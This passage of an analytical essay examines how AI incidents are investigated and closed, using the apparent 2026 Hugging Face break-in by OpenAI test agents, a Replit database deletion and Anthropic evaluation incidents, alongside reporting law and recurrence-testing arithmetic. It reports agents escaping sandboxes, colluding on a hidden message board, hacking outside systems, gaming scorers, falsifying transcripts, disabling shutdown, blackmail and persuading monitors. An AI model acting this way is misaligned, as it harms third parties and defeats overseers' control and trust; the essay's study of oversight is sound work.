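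Lemkin found the problem himself and complained in public. On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said Replit was automatically separating live databases from those under development. He also promised a refund, a post-mortem and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

Separating the databases was a good repair because it protects live data no matter why an agent runs a destructive command. However, it does not show whether the agent would still ignore an order to stop if it had access to something else. Masad effectively closed the case within days of the deletion with a post that named the fault, the repair and the compensation. Replit may have later counted how often its agents ignored such orders, but no rule required it to.

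### A repair that lasted two days

The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for a way to pass the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and its August technical report traces the trouble back to the spring.

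| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another messages on a shared internal service during training, and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Probed the research network during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the shared service, having already taken administrator control of it | Responders took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the flaws they had found |
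| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Gained wide control of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the tests and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

As a software repair, the work of 5 and 6 July was quick and competent. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, so the repair was at least partly effective. But less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent got back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw.

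For those two days, staff treated the incident as closed. They had fixed the immediate fault, and apparently nobody was assigned to watch for a repeat. The internal team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call staff had connected it with the alert in June. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or realise what it meant that agents were cooperating. The information was spread across different offices, as the CIA's reports about KSM had been.

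The agents that found a new way to communicate on 8 July ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the first message board and the unauthorised internet access existed, and it may have picked up the habit during that training. If so, no repair to the shared service could have removed the habit.

### Who may stop a test, and who may restart it

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff discovered the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

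OpenAI then stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of research models. On 28 July the company announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible. A day later it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed.

Retiring that model alone would not have been enough. Some of the agents that took control of OpenAI's systems on 19 July ran on a different internal model, and the agents reused material that earlier ones had left. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the break-in, was already on sale, although customers used it with safeguards that were removed for the test.

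On 27 June, staff needed a reason to stop an activity. Under the plan OpenAI published in August, the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company was judging its own system, and the people who made the estimate already knew what to look for.

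OpenAI is also writing rules on who may halt a test, isolate a system or approve its return. Its conditions for switching models back on concern their surroundings, such as network limits, monitoring and review. They do not include a measurement of how often the behaviour still occurs, though OpenAI also promises wider testing for unauthorised actions. Fortune (2026) reports that in August the company paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security.

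### What outsiders could examine

OpenAI gave three researchers from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research access for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

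The researchers also disagreed with OpenAI's first account, given in July, that the agents were hunting for the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received impossible tasks, which the test's builders had not intended. Better protection for the answers would do little to stop agents from trying to fool the scorer, but weeding out impossible tasks would remove a common reason for cheating.

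The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but mostly the last week. It excluded the incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, adds that the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. METR also acknowledged pressure not to be too harsh, because other companies might otherwise not let investigators in.

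The only public account of whether staff closed the earlier alarms too soon comes from OpenAI. It is fairly believable because OpenAI volunteered an embarrassing fact, that its staff let the June run continue.

OpenAI's report did not settle the matter for everyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records. According to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026), OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute each disclosed further cases on 5 August. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents. Reuters then tied OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German wiki in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. As The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German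 wiki* explains, outside researchers discovered the hijacking, which none of the monitoring in place had caught.

### What an investigation needs to record

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an incident involving an AI agent into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent had at the time. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out.

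All three apply to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and the test gave agents impossible tasks and a service they could all reach. The cognitive error is the most worrying part, because METR found agents that recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Clearer instructions alone might not have stopped them.

To find such causes, Ezell and colleagues argue, an investigator needs three kinds of record:

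- complete activity logs, including the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and its actions
- documents on the system, with the exact version of the model and a log of recent changes
- details of each tool, such as what it allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access and what errors occurred

With these, an investigator can rerun the same agent under the same conditions and see whether the event was a one-off. Outsiders who lack them have to trust that a repair works. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues note that the public notices left out the logs and patch details that an outsider would need to judge whether the fix was adequate.

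Companies also delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. There are good privacy reasons for a short limit. But if OpenAI had applied a 30-day limit to its research systems, the messages from May would have been gone when it began investigating in late July.

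Logs can also be misleading. METR judged that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues also cite an experiment by Baker and others in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. A company that tried to fix its model this way might remove the warning sign without stopping the behaviour.

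Asking the agent is not much use either. Replit's agent was wrong about the lost data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

Everything above concerns one incident at a time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes that work from looking for patterns across many incidents, and warns that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) have started looking for such patterns by cataloguing 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents. In 336 of them, a generative AI agent had itself acted, and 81 of those (24 percent) caused actual harm. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers. Kumar and colleagues note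 that the 24 percent reflects what people choose to publish, so it does not show how often agents in use cause harm.

A registry of public events also leaves out incidents that companies don't disclose. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for much deeper access in future investigations, including the ability to rerun the models and search training data for similar incidents. Such a search is the most direct way to find repeat incidents, and only the developer can allow it.

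### What the law requires

The main reporting laws apply to companies that develop the most capable models, so they would not normally cover a business that only uses an agent.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| What counts | A "critical safety incident" of one of four kinds, three of which require actual harm | The same definition | A "serious incident" that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights |
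| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Harmless failed attempt | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | The same | Not reportable by itself |
| What ends the duty | Filing the report | Filing the report | Under the code, a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution |

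In California, the company itself first judges whether an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Only the fourth kind of incident can cover a failed attempt. The model must have used deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

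In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these conditions to the Hugging Face break-in and found each of them uncertain, especially the last. They object that a company would often need a full investigation to know whether it had to report, although reporting is meant to produce that information. On 10 August, a state official told a hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. His office later said that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

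That is a fair reason to have some threshold, since an office that received reports of every failed attempt would soon stop reading them. But the current threshold excluded an incident in which hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers. Even OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

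A company that must report an incident in California need give little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. It does not have to explain the cause, test the repair or report again later. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. In principle, that makes the office responsible for looking across cases, but it will have few to look at if events like the one in July do not qualify.

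The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a model acting without a user's request, if the episode gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's narrower definition, as does Illinois's SB 315.

The EU's rules do the most to keep a case open. The AI Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. A company that signs it must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, analyse the root cause, and report any connected patterns it has detected, including data on near misses. A harmless attempt can therefore reach the regulator, but only after a related one has done serious harm. The company is also the first to judge when an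 incident is resolved.

Another gap is that these duties begin only once a company has put a model on the market, as The Next Web notes, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It is less clear that the gap covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in and was on the market. OpenAI did file a report with the EU about the German wiki. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little more willing to file.

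### Measuring the behaviour again

None of these laws requires a company to show that the behaviour has become rarer before it closes an incident. A company can find out with a recurrence test, which runs repeated trials after a fix to measure whether the same kind of behaviour still occurs. Developers and testing firms already publish measurements that partly serve this purpose.

A general assessment is of limited use in following up a particular incident. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, its automated assessment rated the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. But an overall score can be low even if one kind of behaviour is common, so the follow-up requires the figure for the kind involved in the incident.

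The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a narrower test that compares 20 models from different developers on how often their agents cheat at ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

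OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data and make it harder for developers to train a model to pass.

These scores compare different models, so they don't measure the effect of any one repair. But some of the most capable models cheat least, so a capable agent does not have to be one that cheats often. For OpenAI the result is encouraging but covers only part of the problem. Gray Swan tested a released model on everyday work, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with their safeguards reduced, and most of the damage came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

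## What the 1993 case implies for a botched AI action

The years between 1993 and 2001 suggest that a botched AI action, like a failed attack, is evidence of the system's aim as well as its abilities. Blocking the route it used leaves the aim in place, so the people handling the case should close it only once they have evidence about the aim.

The argument fits Ramzi Yousef and his uncle well but an AI agent less well, and some of its steps are stronger than others.

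### What a failure is evidence of

An AI agent's bad action is much harder to interpret than the 1993 bombing, because the bombers wrote down what they wanted and why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knowingly went against the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it caused harm without realising. It lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations.

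In one case, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism for shutting them down, even after being told to leave it alone. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about which of two instructions took priority. The behaviour disappeared once the prompt gave priority to the shutdown. In another, Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction telling Claude Opus 4.1 to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The share of runs in which it blackmailed someone fell from 86 percent to 18 percent, a large drop that still leaves the remaining cases unexplained.

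These cases show that the first step of the argument is weaker for AI than it was in 1993. They were chosen to make the post's point, though, so they don't show that most alarming behaviour is innocent.

"Aim" also has to have a weaker meaning when applied to an AI. The post treats a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behavior across many situations, regardless of what happens inside the model. In that sense, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had the aim of passing a test, though they had no grudge against Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent had already broken into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, because the application hosted a related test. The agent found no answers there and used the application as a base for later attacks.

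Yousef's circle kept returning to American targets because of what they symbolized. An AI agent with no such motive may next target any system that holds something useful, so adding protection to the last system it targeted would achieve even less than the planters around the World Trade Center did.

### Closing the route

The evidence for the second step is stronger from AI than from the 1993 case. Nobody can show that the Port Authority's barriers pushed Khalid Sheikh Mohammed towards aircraft. At OpenAI, engineers closed the known flaws in a shared service, but within two days agents had used a different flaw to get back on the internet.

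This may be because the repair left impossible tasks in place, so agents still had a reason to look for a way out. According to OpenAI's figures, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym before the incident. Those tasks were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on their message board.

Sometimes, though, repairing the route is enough. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program run faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape the monitoring, it will probably look for a way around the filter. The company needs to know why the model acted before it can choose the right repair.

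### What can persist

After the 1993 bombing, the threat persisted in people and in the camps that had trained them. An AI system's tendencies can persist in its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model responds. A company can run thousands of copies from one set of weights, so stopping one agent leaves the rest running, and retiring the whole model does more. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity in the Hugging Face attack, so shelving the internal research model removed the main participant.

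The training process can outlast any model it produces. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original through a flaw in the testing interface, copied it and received a high score. Such a process is more like the Khaldan camp than like Yousef, because it can keep producing models that behave this way after one is shut down, just as the camp could keep training people after some of its graduates were imprisoned.

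*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a direct test of this idea. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments (tasks with automatic scoring) that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not go nearly as far. Because the experiment used a high concentration of flawed tasks, it shows what flawed training can do, but not what caused any particular incident.

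Agents can also leave behind material that later agents use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July an agent running on a different OpenAI model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.

### What investigators can do with a model

Investigators have options with a model that nobody had with Yousef. They can put it back into the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, and its developer can change or undo its tendencies. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed a model in training writing notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned, apparently a habit it had learned from tasks that did have one. The company threw away three days of training, went back to an earlier version and altered the tasks.

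These are large advantages, but a company has to preserve them. Rerunning an incident requires the logs and system records that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep, and even those can't reproduce a live outside website. It also requires the model, and OpenAI had locked away the one behind most of the break-in. METR could not query it, and neither could OpenAI's own researchers, according to METR's report as quoted in a LessWrong discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. Locking up a model that has broken into another company has obvious security benefits. But if nobody may ever run it again under supervision, investigators lose their best way to find out what else it would have done.

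### Three explanations of one incident

The Hugging Face disclosure led Anthropic to look through its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 was taking a test that required it to break into a fictional company. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, a real public software registry. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

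Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

At least three explanations fit these facts. Each predicts something different if investigators run further tests.

| | Accident | Habit tied to a situation | General disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it happened | The model believed the prompt and took a real registry for part of the exercise | Training had taught the model to keep going on this kind of task, so it favoured any reading that let it continue | The model will do harm to finish whatever task it has |
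| If the prompt correctly says the internet is real | It stops | It does it less often, but still does it when stuck | It carries on |
| In ordinary work with no hacking | It does nothing similar | It rarely does anything similar | It takes comparable steps |
| Repair that should work | Fix the connection and the prompt | Retrain on this kind of task and monitor it closely | Retrain the model thoroughly or retire it |

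On 30 July Anthropic favoured something close to the first explanation, calling the incidents nearer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That was reasonable, given that the prompt had been false. A few days later Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the same model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which evaluators had deliberately given it access. This was close to a direct test of the accident explanation, and the result counted against it. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed. In both tests, the model also ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

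By 31 August Anthropic still blamed operational security, but had added two alignment problems, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that in a later assessment, a monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning but only 1 percent when it could, apparently because the reasoning persuaded the monitor as well as the model.

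Anthropic's released models behaved much better in the simulations than the deliberately mistrained one, which is evidence against a general disposition. A habit tied to hacking tests therefore seems to best explain the PyPI case, though the habit covers at least two rather different tests and could be wider.

Repetition helps rule out chance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into a systematic part and a part that varies randomly from run to run. In another of Anthropic's incidents, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. In all four, the model recognised at some point that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Four runs are few, but the pattern doesn't look like random error.

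Finding the cause of a botched AI action takes more than repeating it. *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the Alignment Forum post, relies on independent experiments that support the same explanation, since nobody can check a model's motive directly. The researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, a small coding job that it could not submit until it had fixed a large number of older errors. In 13 percent of runs, it used a forbidden workaround. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as would be expected if it was avoiding effort. It also didn't hide what it had done when given chances to do so. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

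### How many clean runs are enough

A recurrence test can show whether a repair worked, but only if it includes enough runs. Suppose an agent misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs, and the company makes a repair that does nothing. The chance that the next 300 runs are all clean is still about 74 percent (0.999^300). If an engineer initially thought the repair was equally likely to have worked perfectly or failed completely, 300 clean runs should lower their estimate of the chance of failure only from 50 percent to 43 percent.

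If an event never occurs in *n* independent runs, its highest plausible rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/*n*. This is the rate *p* at which all *n* runs would pass without the event only 5 percent of the time. It solves the equation (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small rates the solution is close to 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Chance of this result if the rate is still 1 in 1,000 | Highest plausible rate |
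|---|---|---|
| 300 | 74% | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | 1 in 3,333 |

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. Real rates can be much lower. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organisations, or about 1 in 23,500. It would take about 70,500 clean runs to show that a repair had brought the rate below that level.

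The rule also works only if the runs are alike, and they usually aren't. Four of Anthropic's six came from a single test, whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. If only one run in 100 involves the kind of task that sets off the behaviour, then 3,000 varied runs include about 30 of that kind, and the highest plausible rate for those is still about 1 in 10.

Testing a repair takes fewer runs in a recreated situation where the misbehaviour is common. If an agent misbehaved there in one run out of ten and the repair did nothing, 30 runs in a row would be clean only about 4 percent of the time. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test like this to measure how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. That is good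 evidence for those protections, but they don't change the model's weights.

All these figures are weaker evidence if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Anthropic's researchers could not confidently rule this out, even in runs where the model never mentioned a test.

### Whether early failures prompt action

Thousands of extra runs cost money and delay the next model, so they will happen only if someone wants the answer. Writers on AI call an early failure a "warning shot" if it is alarming enough to make people act, and they have argued for years about whether any early failure would have that effect.

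Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treated COVID-19 as a practice run. He had urged people in the effective altruism movement to use the pandemic to get governments to act sensibly on biological risks, for example by banning research that makes pathogens more dangerous. In his view they achieved "approximately nothing", even though that research had little money behind it and the pandemic had killed tens of millions. He expected governments to do worse on AI, because it has enormous commercial interests behind it and its danger is harder to explain.

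The replies were mixed. One reader in Britain had found pandemic policy easy to influence. Another thought Soares had given up too early, because campaigners normally need six to ten years to pass a significant law. A third listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including September 11, the Y2K computer bug and the Soviet nuclear weapons that the Nunn–Lugar programme was set up to secure. One of Soares's defenders answered that AI is harder than any of these, so a response as good as the one to Y2K would still not be enough.

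September 11 is a poor example for optimists who expect a botched AI action to prompt preventive measures, because governments responded on a huge scale only after the catastrophe. The warning came in 1993, and it led to bollards, better stairwell lights and a larger FBI budget that soon stopped growing. Y2K is a better example because programmers and governments made repairs before anything terrible had happened, though they had a fixed deadline and knew what to fix.

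More recent writers disagree mainly about what makes a warning effective. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers pandemics caused by AI, military uses and attacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that quite possibly no warning will get an adequate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is less sure whether clear warnings will come but says people are not prepared to make full use of them. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an event persuades mostly those who have already worked out what it would mean. The briefing George Tenet received on Zacarias Moussaoui supports this, since Tenet had no theory that would have made it urgent.

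The essay *Warning shots*, published in 2026 by the newsletter The Real AI, is more hopeful. It argues that politicians could wait for most disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Governments understood nuclear weapons before they had seen one explode. One reader replied that most people change their minds after something visceral, and rarely because of an abstract prediction.

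The summer of 2026 provided some evidence for both sides. OpenAI paused part of its training, moved staff to security and safety, and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure of one led it to check its records, much as the 1993 bombing led the FBI to look for similar groups. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. *Preparing for a warning shot* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier said that much stronger action would depend on better evidence of concrete danger. By the end of August, his company wanted the industry to adopt a verifiable way of pacing AI development as soon as possible.

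Outside the companies, the first response was slower. Within a week of the disclosure, CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) called for action, and Rep. Lieu's office followed in August with *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. But The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) complained that barely anyone had treated the break-in as a scandal. This early response fits Soares's low expectations of governments. In 2022, one of his readers had imagined that a warning might make AI companies slow down without any change in policy, and for a few weeks something like that happened. But the companies decide for themselves when a pause ends, and both had restarted some of the work by the end of August.

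### The four steps applied to Hugging Face

The 9/11 Commission's four steps against surprise attack would have given OpenAI specific actions to take in late May, when one of its teams first noticed the agents' message board.

Anticipating the next attempt would have meant starting from the agent's aim. An agent trying to pass a test it can't solve might look for answers online, get help from other agents or interfere with the scoring, and by July agents had tried all three.

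That list would have led to a set of indicators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes a framework for loss of control over AI that borrows this method, which intelligence analysts call indications and warning. For ExploitGym, useful indicators might have included two supposedly isolated agents referring to each other, or an agent using an unusually large amount of reasoning on a task no model had solved. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning accounted for most of the incident. Such a sign is rare enough to be worth checking, as is a suspected extremist paying cash for time on a 747 simulator.

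Collecting the evidence would have been easy, because OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Anthropic said its monitoring had also missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Both companies had watched their models' daily work more closely than the tests designed to bring out their most dangerous skills.

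OpenAI could have separated the shared service from the internet and removed the impossible tasks. It had more than six weeks to do so between the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May and the attack on Hugging Face's servers in July. An agent reaching the internet from a closed test was recognisable as a problem at the time, although good indicators are easier to choose after an attack, and OpenAI admits that it used hindsight to improve its monitors.

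In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who ran the US government's cybersecurity agency from 2021 to 2025, proposes doing this nationally. A council of AI companies and intelligence officials would meet weekly to identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent incidents. It would send its assessment to one White House official with the authority to order more tests. Naming one official is the best part of the plan, because so many people before September 11 thought KSM was somebody else's job. But a council that looks for the most dangerous explanation every week will usually be wrong, and its members would need the discipline to say so.

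### Keeping a case open, and what it costs

American aviation can keep a problem open without keeping everyone on alert. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. It addresses each recommendation to a named recipient, and the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has 90 days to answer. The recommendation stays formally open until the NTSB accepts what the recipient has done or records that it failed to act acceptably.

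TWA Flight 800 shows the difference between closing a criminal case and fixing a safety problem. The FBI ended its investigation in November 1997 after finding no evidence of a crime. The NTSB had recommended in December 1996 that the FAA reduce explosive vapour in fuel tanks, and it kept pressing until the FAA issued a rule in July 2008. Investigators never established for certain what had ignited the vapour, but reducing it makes a tank safer regardless of the ignition source.

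Eleven years would be too long for AI, where companies replace models within months. A recommendation about one model would soon be out of date, so recommendations should go to whoever runs the training. The NTSB also has legal powers to obtain evidence, while METR had only the access OpenAI agreed to give.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an investigation should answer, including whether the agent would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned repair reaches the cause. Together with the arithmetic, METR's questions suggest some conditions for closing a confirmed incident:

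1. The company has said which explanation it favours and has run a test that could have proved it wrong.
2. It has published how often the behaviour recurs after the repair, in the original situation and in altered ones, with the number of runs.
3. It has searched older logs and training data for the same behaviour.
4. Someone outside the team that made the repair has agreed to close the case.
5. A named person will repeat the test on the next model from the same training process.

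These conditions don't require anyone to prove why a model acted as it did. If the behaviour stays rare when investigators change the task, the tools and the obstacle, the company can reasonably close the case even if the reason is still disputed.

They would take far too many resources to use for every alert. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed would raise about 1,410 false alarms for six real cases. Tired reviewers then start to dismiss real warnings. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer. Public alarms can also do harm, because people are less likely to believe the next real case after a sensational story turns out to have an innocent explanation.

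A confirmed incident is different because it has already been separated from the false alarms. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of AI processing at list prices, not counting anyone's time. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents at the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigating all 44 at that price would cost about $18 million, and most were probably much smaller than the Hugging Face incident. Investigating 1,410 false alarms at the same price would cost more than $560 million.
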